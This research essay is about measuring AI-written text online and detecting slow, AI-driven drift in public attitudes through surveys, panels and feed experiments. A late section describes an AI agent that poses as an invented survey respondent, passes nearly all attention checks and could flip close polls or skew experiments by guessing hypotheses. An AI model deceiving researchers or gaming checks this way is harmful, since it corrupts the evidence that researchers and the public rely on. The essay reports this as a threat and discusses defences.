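Detectors are better at estimating how much AI text a large collection contains than at judging a single text, because researchers can correct a total for known error rates without knowing which texts the detector misjudged. Bestvater and colleagues ran two versions of the Pangram detector on 62,370 web pages and got similar totals. The versions agreed on 96 percent of pages, but mostly because both classified the great majority as human. If each version flagged about the same number of pages as AI text, the published agreement figures imply that fewer than half of the pages flagged by either version were flagged by both.

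Different companies' detectors disagree too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. Error rates also depend on which labels count as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident results were also counted.

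If a detector misclassifies one story, an estimate covering thousands of stories hardly changes, but the story's writer can lose a prize. Visokay and colleagues write that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the researchers wrote their paper.

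Totals can also be wrong if the errors all go in one direction. Ren and colleagues trained a widely used estimation method on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, before AI writing was common. It classified 15 percent of the sentences as AI-written, apparently because scientists' style had changed. Detectors trained on human writing from before 2022 may become less reliable in the same way, and recent writing that is certainly human is expensive to obtain.

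### Why AI authorship isn't evidence of a campaign

Even a perfect AI-text detector couldn't identify a campaign. Suppose ordinary tenants used AI to help write 2,000 posts on a residents' forum, and a camera manufacturer's fake accounts used it to write another 20. The detector would correctly flag all 2,020, but 99 percent would be from ordinary tenants. It would also miss any fake accounts run by people who write their own posts.

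Cinus and colleagues found no consistent connection between AI text and coordination. Coordinated accounts posted more AI text than other accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook and about the same amount on X. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) looks for patterns across a whole body of posts and, by design, makes no claims about whether AI wrote any particular one.

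Some models can also identify individual writers. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given single comments by very active Reddit users and named the right account for 69 percent of them. This helps little against newly invented tenants, because the models identify people whose earlier writing they have probably seen. A real tenant who has posted for years and now complains anonymously about her landlord's camera would be easier to expose.

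### Varied and quiet campaigns

Posts in an AI-written campaign need not share any wording, which weakens every method that matches text. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this by adding invented AI-written campaigns to real data from 195 public Telegram channels about conflicts in the Middle East. They knew which channels they had planted, whereas investigators of real campaigns almost never know exactly which channels are involved.

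Methods that look for identical text found only the campaigns that reused the same text. Comparing the meaning of posts identified every campaign that posted heavily, even when its channels wrote in different languages. But it worked poorly for campaigns that posted little. At most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to such a campaign.

When sensitive enough to catch 80 percent of the channels in one quiet campaign, the method also wrongly flagged about 17 percent of genuine channels. The error rate was about 30 percent for channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2 percent for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli ones. Some of the groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but channels that relay the same sources evidently look coordinated even when they aren't.

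Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents ran the ordinary channels too. Every detection method failed there because the agents' posts were about 40 times more alike than those of real channels, so the planted campaigns no longer stood out. All the agents used one model, which exaggerates the problem, but posts on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with similar models. Some agents also picked up a campaign's message and repeated it in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them. A real tenant persuaded by a campaign might also be mistaken for one of its fake accounts.

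Investigators can also use evidence from outside the posts themselves. Platforms can see which accounts log in from the same internet addresses, when accounts were created and who paid for advertising. Twitter said it used internet addresses, along with information from industry partners and law enforcement, to identify some of the networks it removed. Payments and internal documents can be even stronger evidence because they can reveal a campaign's purpose. The New York investigation of the net neutrality comments relied on such documents, and the study of China's commenters relied on leaked emails.

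### What outside researchers can see

Outside researchers can't see most of these records, and they have lost access to some of the data they used to have. Cinus and colleagues collected Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, which Meta has since closed. The researchers who studied TikTok couldn't test some forms of similarity because the platform's research interface didn't provide the necessary data. Telegram lets researchers download posts from public channels, but it publishes no data on networks it has removed.

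Silva and colleagues' 2026 study used old influence operations on Twitter, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to invent the campaigns they studied. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request data from the largest platforms.

### Labels on AI-generated text

Governments have also begun to require labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

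The European duty to disclose probably doesn't cover the parcel story, since a short story about neighbours isn't meant to inform the public. A magazine could also rely on the exception for text that an editor has reviewed. Operators who hide their identity are unlikely to label their posts voluntarily.

AI labels may have more effect on stories than on arguments. They made stories less persuasive in Chu and Liu's experiments, but in a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, arguments about public policy were about as persuasive with a label as without one. Neither result shows what happens when labels are common. Readers may stop noticing them if a fifth of the posts on a forum have one, and the labels still won't show which posts a camera manufacturer paid for.

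### Drift without a campaign

Undirected drift involves no coordination to detect. If a thousand editors independently asked the same model for a story about quarrelling neighbours, a method that compares meaning might link their websites to a single campaign. That would be a false alarm, and removing the sites would punish people who had deceived nobody. A more accurate method would find no campaign, even if the stories were changing what readers thought their neighbours would accept.

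## How slow change in a population can be measured

If a drift has no organiser, investigators can't find it by examining accounts and have to look for it in what people think. They would need to show first that attitudes have moved, and then that AI content moved them, rather than something else such as cheaper cameras or a run of parcel thefts. Pollsters can detect the movement with enough interviews over enough years. To show that AI content caused it, researchers need groups of people who have read different things for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

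### How many people a survey needs

Suppose half of a city's tenants accept hallway cameras, and acceptance rises by half a point a year. A pollster who questions a new random sample each year will get slightly different results by chance alone. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two surveys, she needs about this many people in each:

people per survey = 7.85 × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

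Here p is the share of people who accept cameras and d is the size of the change, with one percentage point written as 0.01. The number 7.85 comes from the 80 percent chance of detecting the change and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Change in acceptance | People per survey | Time to build up at half a point a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 2 years |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4 years |
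| 3 points | 4,400 | 6 years |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 10 years |

An ordinary national poll has 1,000 to 1,600 respondents, so it would take a decade or more to detect this drift. The General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since the 1970s, had about 1,500 respondents per survey before 1994 and has had about 3,000 since. Even 3,000 people are too few to reliably detect a change smaller than about 3.6 points, or seven years of drift.

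Pollsters can do a little better by using every survey instead of just the first and last. If the drift is perfectly steady, a straight line fitted through nine yearly polls of 1,570 people would reveal it after eight years. But opinion seldom moves so steadily, as the swings after Edward Snowden's disclosures showed. These figures also assume simple random samples. Most pollsters give some answers more weight to make up for people who didn't respond. This makes the results less precise, so they need more interviews than the table shows.

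### Changed minds and new generations

A population's average can also change without anybody changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. In 1989 the sociologist Glen Firebaugh described a simple way to separate the two processes using repeated cross-sections. Researchers fit a regression that estimates how much acceptance rises each year among people born in the same year, and how much higher it is for each later year of birth. Then they calculate

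changed minds = yearly rise among people born in the same year × years between surveys

replacement = rise for each later birth year × change in the average birth year

Suppose acceptance of cameras rises by 0.3 points a year among people born in the same year, and is 0.2 points higher for each later birth year. Over ten years, people changing their minds adds 3 points. If the average adult's birth year moves six years later in that time, the replacement of older adults by younger ones adds another 1.2 points.

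*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied this method to the General Social Survey. The share of Americans who considered same-sex relationships "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. The table shows how many percentage points each process contributed.

| Period | Total change | Changed minds | Replacement |
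|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | about +17 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about +27 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Before 1991, younger and more accepting people were replacing older ones, while people already in the population were becoming less accepting. The total changed little because these two effects partly offset each other. The method is approximate. For that period, the two contributions add up to only 0.2 points, while the surveys recorded a change of 3.5.

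The method also can't separate the effects of the times from the effects of getting older, because people who change their minds over ten years also age ten years. If people worry more about burglary as they age, some will come to accept cameras whatever they read, and the method will count this as changed minds.

Few people join or leave the adult population in five years, so nearly all of a drift that fast would have to come from people changing their minds. Adults may not do so that readily. In *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts using 183 questions that the General Social Survey had asked the same people three times. If people keep updating their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their views are settled and their answers vary randomly around them, the first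 and second answers should predict the third equally well. The results were mixed but fitted settled views somewhat better. Attitudes to gay men and lesbians were an important exception, according to Kranjac and Wagmiller.

On this evidence, slow drift might appear mainly in people who grow up reading AI text, and might take decades. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer-running panels that adults' attitudes do change after major life transitions. People may also have no settled view of something new, so a tenant who has never lived with a hallway camera may have little existing opinion to change.

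### What panels add

Polls showed which generations of Americans had become more supportive of same-sex marriage. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2019) points out that they did not show why people had changed their minds within their own lifetimes. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show whether the tenants who became more accepting of cameras had read the most AI fiction, had lost a parcel, or both.

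Researchers can't treat every changed answer as a changed mind. PPC Land (2026) describes a study by Libby Jenke and Gary King, based on 59 surveys, in which about 23 percent of respondents gave different answers when asked the same question twice in one survey. At that rate, if 1,000 tenants were asked twice about cameras, about 230 would appear to change their minds even if none had. Random mistakes in answering also make real changes look smaller. If each answer has a 13 percent chance of being a mistake, which would produce about that many reversals, a real shift of five percentage points shows up as less than four.

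Panels still need fewer people than separate samples, because each person serves as her own comparison and inconsistent answers in opposite directions largely cancel out in the average. If an evenly split panel gave inconsistent answers at this rate and nothing else changed, about 720 people would be enough to detect a measured shift of five points. Two separate samples would need about 1,570 people each.

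The main weakness of panels is that people leave, and those who stay may be unusual. Being on a panel may also change its members. Someone who is asked every spring whether she minds hallway cameras may start noticing them. Researchers can check for this by asking a fresh sample the same questions each year and comparing its answers with the panel's. The fresh sample also includes new adults and recent arrivals, who are missing from the original panel.

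### Keeping the question the same

The meaning of a survey question can change even if its wording doesn't. In 2015 "a camera in the hallway" probably suggested a device that recorded video for a landlord to look through after a theft. By 2030 it may suggest one that recognises each tenant and reports unusual visitors. If acceptance fell, tenants might have come to dislike cameras more, or they might be reacting to a kind of camera they would always have disliked. "AI" is an even less stable term, since people who answered questions about it in 2021 had never used ChatGPT.

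A fixed vignette, a short description that researchers repeat word for word each year, reduces this problem. For example:

*A landlord installs a camera in the hallway of a block of flats. It records everyone who passes. Only the landlord can watch the recordings, and the system deletes them after 30 days. It doesn't identify anyone.*

Vignettes also become dated. If nobody sells such a simple camera in ten years, respondents may find the description quaint, or assume that the landlord is lying about what the camera does. Pollsters can keep the original vignette and add a second one about a newer device. If they have to reword a question, they should ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one for at least a year, to measure how much of a change comes from the wording.

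After each vignette, respondents should say whether they would mind the camera and then estimate how many of 100 tenants in similar buildings would mind it. The second question measures the perceived norm and needs fewer respondents than the first, because a number contains more information than a yes or no. If estimates typically vary by about 25 points around their average, about 390 people per survey would be enough to detect a five-point change. Pollsters can then compare the average estimate with the share of tenants who actually mind. If the estimate falls while the real share stays the same, people have come to underestimate how many others object.

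Instead of running surveys, researchers could also count how often online posts object to cameras. Such counts are cheap, cover every day and can reach back to before ChatGPT. But they no longer measure only what people think, because AI now writes some of the posts. Suppose that 40 percent of human-written posts about cameras contain an objection and 20 percent of AI-written ones do. If the AI share of posts rises from zero to 30 percent, the share with an objection falls from 40 to 34 percent, even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers can't reliably correct for this with AI detectors, which do badly on short posts. These counts are more useful for auditing content than for replacing surveys of readers.

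### Violence on television and fear of crime

Even a perfect record of changing attitudes wouldn't show what caused the change. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014) is the best attempt to connect changes in stories with changes in opinion over a long period. Twenty trained students counted the violent sequences in 475 hours of popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010. The rate fell from 6.5 per hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996, then rose to 3.7 by 2010.

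Jamieson and Romer compared these rates with answers to a Gallup question about whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where the respondent would be afraid to walk alone at night. Gallup didn't ask the question every year, so there were 25 yearly figures. They chose Gallup's telephone polls over the General Social Survey partly because the latter interviewed people at home, and people who are afraid of strangers may not let an interviewer in.

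Television violence and public fear both fell and later rose, so their yearly figures correlated (r = .47). But any two things that follow similar long curves will correlate, whether or not they are connected. Jamieson and Romer therefore fitted a smooth curve to each series, subtracted it and analysed what was left. They were asking whether fear was above its long-term trend in years when television violence was above its own.

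Without further controls, the remaining correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = .22). It became clear only when the analysis also controlled for the official crime rate and for whether people thought local crime was rising. In that model, one extra violent sequence per hour was associated with about one percentage point more fear (95 percent interval 0.5 to 1.4). A result that depends on the choice of controls is fragile with only 25 data points. There is a plausible reason the controls mattered, though. With the trends removed, television tended to be more violent in years when real crime was lower, which could have hidden an effect on fear.

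Violence on screen did not predict whether people thought there was more crime in their area than a year earlier. Their answers followed the official crime rate. Jamieson and Romer suggest that drama frightens viewers by absorbing them in the story, without changing what they believe about the world. This explanation doesn't fit well with Shrum's account, in which stories mainly affect estimates of how common things are. But people have other sources of information about crime in their own area, and the question was about a change since last year. A question about crime in the whole country might have produced a different result.

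The main problem for measuring slow drift is that the researchers had to remove the smooth curves, which accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in television violence and 75 percent of the variation in fear. If decades of violent drama had slowly made Americans more fearful, much of that effect would have been in the curves. The remaining variation could show only whether fear responded to television within about a year.

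The effect of AI text on attitudes is hardest to measure when both change steadily. Suppose exposure to AI text grows by exactly eight points a year and acceptance of cameras by exactly half a point. The two series correlate perfectly, but acceptance would correlate just as well with anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of parcels people order. The correlation therefore can't identify the cause. Subtracting the trends doesn't help, because it leaves only zeros in both series. More years of data wouldn't help either, unless exposure to AI text at some point jumped or fell.

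Jamieson and Romer acknowledge that only carefully controlled experiments with long exposure could settle whether violent drama causes fear.

### Staggered rollouts

When AI content arrives in some places before others, researchers can compare how attitudes change in each place. La Ferrara and colleagues used this method to study whether Brazilian soap operas affected births. A magazine publisher might introduce AI-written serials in one city two years before another. If acceptance of cameras rose by six points in the first city and two in the second, the serials might account for the four-point difference.

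This comparison needs more interviews than measuring a simple trend, because chance affects the results of both surveys in both cities. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 3,140 people per city in each survey. Even then, a burglary scare in one city could produce the whole difference. Surveying dozens of cities would help more than adding thousands of interviews in the same two, especially if the publisher chose the order of the cities at random.

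The bigger obstacle is that AI companies usually release products in many countries within weeks or months, which leaves little time to compare countries with and without them. Even Change.org's staggered release of its drafting tool left only eleven weeks for comparison, which was long enough to measure effects on signatures but probably not on norms.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can also change what people see in their feeds without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved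 those posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

After a week, users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were trying to give the answers the researchers wanted. But the researchers measured these feelings the day after the experiment ended and didn't test how long the change lasted.

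*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer experiment, in which 9,386 people used altered or normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Five groups each had a different algorithm. One favoured posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and another added news from reliable outlets. Together, the changes reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which is roughly one percentage point on a question that divides people evenly.

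The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. An effect of two degrees a week that accumulated without fading would have exceeded 30 degrees after four months. The comparison is loose because the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, but it does not support the idea that small effects keep adding up. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect had levelled off by the end. They may also have underestimated the full effect of a platform change, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and participants' friends still had their usual feeds.

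The experiment included one measure close to a perceived norm, which was how much support for political violence participants thought there was. This didn't change. Participants had seen an altered feed, but they had no reason to think everybody else had.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching the other way had no significant effect on these views. Party loyalty didn't change after either switch.

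The researchers found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that people generally kept following the accounts they had found through it after they switched it off. This likely explains the difference. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

In an experiment, hiding AI-written stories for three months might not change the attitudes of people who have read them for years, even if the stories influenced those attitudes at the beginning. Researchers should therefore also run experiments that add AI content for people who have seen little of it. Such people are becoming harder to find, which is a reason to start soon.

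The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities. Views on hallway cameras might shift as easily as opinions on a news story, or they might depend on a deeper sense of what a home is for. These feed experiments can't show which is true because they mostly changed explicitly political posts. A new experiment could use the same software to move up posts in which a camera happens to solve a problem.

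### Giving households different stories

The most direct test would extend the serial-fiction experiment to several months. Researchers would randomly assign each household a version in which the neighbours settle their quarrels either with a recording or by talking. Both versions would end happily.

Detecting a five-point difference in acceptance would take about 1,600 households in each group. This assumes that 30 percent of households drop out and that researchers use each person's answer from before the experiment to reduce random variation. Researchers should question people again six months after the serial ends to see whether any difference lasts.

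The dose matters as much as the length. A serial with a camera in every episode would test a level of exposure that hardly anyone reaches in ordinary life. A third group, with a camera in only one episode in 25, would make the result easier to apply to everyday reading, but the effect would probably be smaller, so researchers would need far more households to detect it. They could also test the effect of a shared audience by assigning whole apartment buildings to one version, but this would take more people because neighbours' answers tend to be alike.

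### Survey answers written by AI

All of these designs depend on people answering the questions themselves. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and education. It remembers its earlier answers, reads at a believable speed and makes typing errors. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. Using the agent cost about five cents per completed survey, while a typical survey might pay a respondent $1.50.

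A few such answers can change a close result. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents, Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led. A camera manufacturer that replaced 32 of 1,600 answers with favourable ones could move an evenly split poll by one point, as much as two years of drift at half a point a year.

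Fraudulent answers could also look like slow drift, even if no one intended it. Suppose the share of answers that come from AI rises from zero to 10 percent over ten years, and AI accepts the camera in 80 percent of its answers while people remain evenly split. Measured acceptance would rise from 50 to 53 percent. The same AI leaning that might influence readers through stories would have entered the survey directly, and the data would look as if people's attitudes had changed.

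Agents could also bias experiments by guessing the hypothesis. Westwood had the agent take part in a well-known study of whether people are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. It usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers supported it more strongly than real people's had. An agent that received the camera serial might guess what the researchers expected and report that it now minded cameras less.

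Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood confuses three things: people who use a chatbot to help with an answer, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that operate undetected in a survey company's panel. Westwood demonstrated only the second. A panel company can also check a member's device, location and past behaviour, which an agent would have to fake for months. The distinction between the three is fair, though one of the critics works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

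Measured rates of AI involvement in online research vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but around 16 percent of 400 from a thirteenth. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident AI involvement in up to 45 percent of submissions in the researchers' own work. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work. A pollster who changed suppliers halfway through a ten-year series could therefore create a false jump in measured opinion.

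The best defence is to control who can take part. In address-based sampling, researchers invite people at randomly chosen postal addresses, so a fraudster can't simply sign up. Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune to fake respondents. An invited person could still ask a chatbot what to write, but has little reason to when the question is whether she would mind a camera. Researchers who can't afford to recruit everyone this way could run a smaller address-based survey alongside a cheaper online one. If acceptance rises only in the online survey, they should suspect a problem with the respondents before attributing the rise to the stories.

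Pollsters should avoid replacing respondents with AI. Some companies now use AI models to predict what people would think, according to the Pew Research Center. These predictions can't be evidence of drift, because they come from the same kind of system whose influence is being studied.

### A monitoring plan

A useful programme could begin by surveying 10,000 people a year, recruited by post. If acceptance of cameras rose steadily by half a point a year, five annual surveys would be enough to detect it. No baseline exists from before AI text became common, but researchers can still get one for practices few people have experienced yet, such as an AI system that watches a hallway and messages the landlord about visitors. They should write vignettes describing these practices now and keep the wording fixed. Respondents would say what they think of each practice and estimate what other tenants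 think.

A separate panel would record what people read. If a third of its members read a lot of AI text and a third read little, about 3,300 people finishing the study could reveal a three-point difference in how much the two groups' estimates of their neighbours' views had changed. Half might leave over five years, so the researchers would need to recruit about 6,600. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that recruiting through advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation of its browser extension. At those prices, recruitment alone would cost $330,000 to $600,000.

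The logs would have to include phones, chatbots and e-books, since a desktop extension misses most of what people read. They would also bias the panel, because people who let researchers record everything they read are probably more comfortable with monitoring than most. Comparing the panel's answers with those of the postal sample would show how unusual the panel's members are. Storing only counts of AI text and camera scenes might persuade more private people to join.

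Auditors would run the content audit on a sample of what panel members had read, every year and whenever a widely used model changed. If AI text portrayed cameras no more favourably than human text did, the researchers would have no reason to expect it to make people more accepting of cameras.

The surveys should also cover comparison topics on which the audit finds no leaning, such as whether tenants should be allowed to keep dogs. Heavy readers of AI text may become more tolerant of many things simply because they are younger or more easygoing than other people. If their views on dogs change as much as their views on cameras, the stories probably aren't responsible. A practice that AI stories portray less favourably than human stories do would provide an even better test, because the researchers could then predict movement in the opposite direction.

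Before the second survey, the researchers should publish their prediction and how they will test it. They might predict that over five years, estimates of how many tenants accept cameras will rise by at least three points more among heavy readers than among light readers, and that estimates of how many accept dogs will show no such difference. The table gives the conclusion they would draw from each result.

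| Estimates about cameras | Estimates about dogs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rise at least three points more among heavy readers | No difference between readers | Evidence for drift, which an experiment should then test |
| Rise at least three points more among heavy readers | Rise by a similar amount among heavy readers | Heavy readers probably differ in some other way |
| Rise equally in both groups | No change | Something changed views of cameras, but the panel can't show what |
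| Don't rise in either group | No change | The prediction failed |
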